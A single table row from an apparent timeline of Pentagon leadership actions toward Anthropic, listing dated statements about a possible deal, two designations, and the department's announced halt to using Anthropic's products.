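| Pentagon leadership | March 4: Michael tells Amodei that a deal is "very close". May 14: Lyons calls for teamwork with industry. | March 3: Hegseth signs two designations. June 14: he says Anthropic is out "forever". September: Michael says the designation still stands. October 5: the department announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products. |
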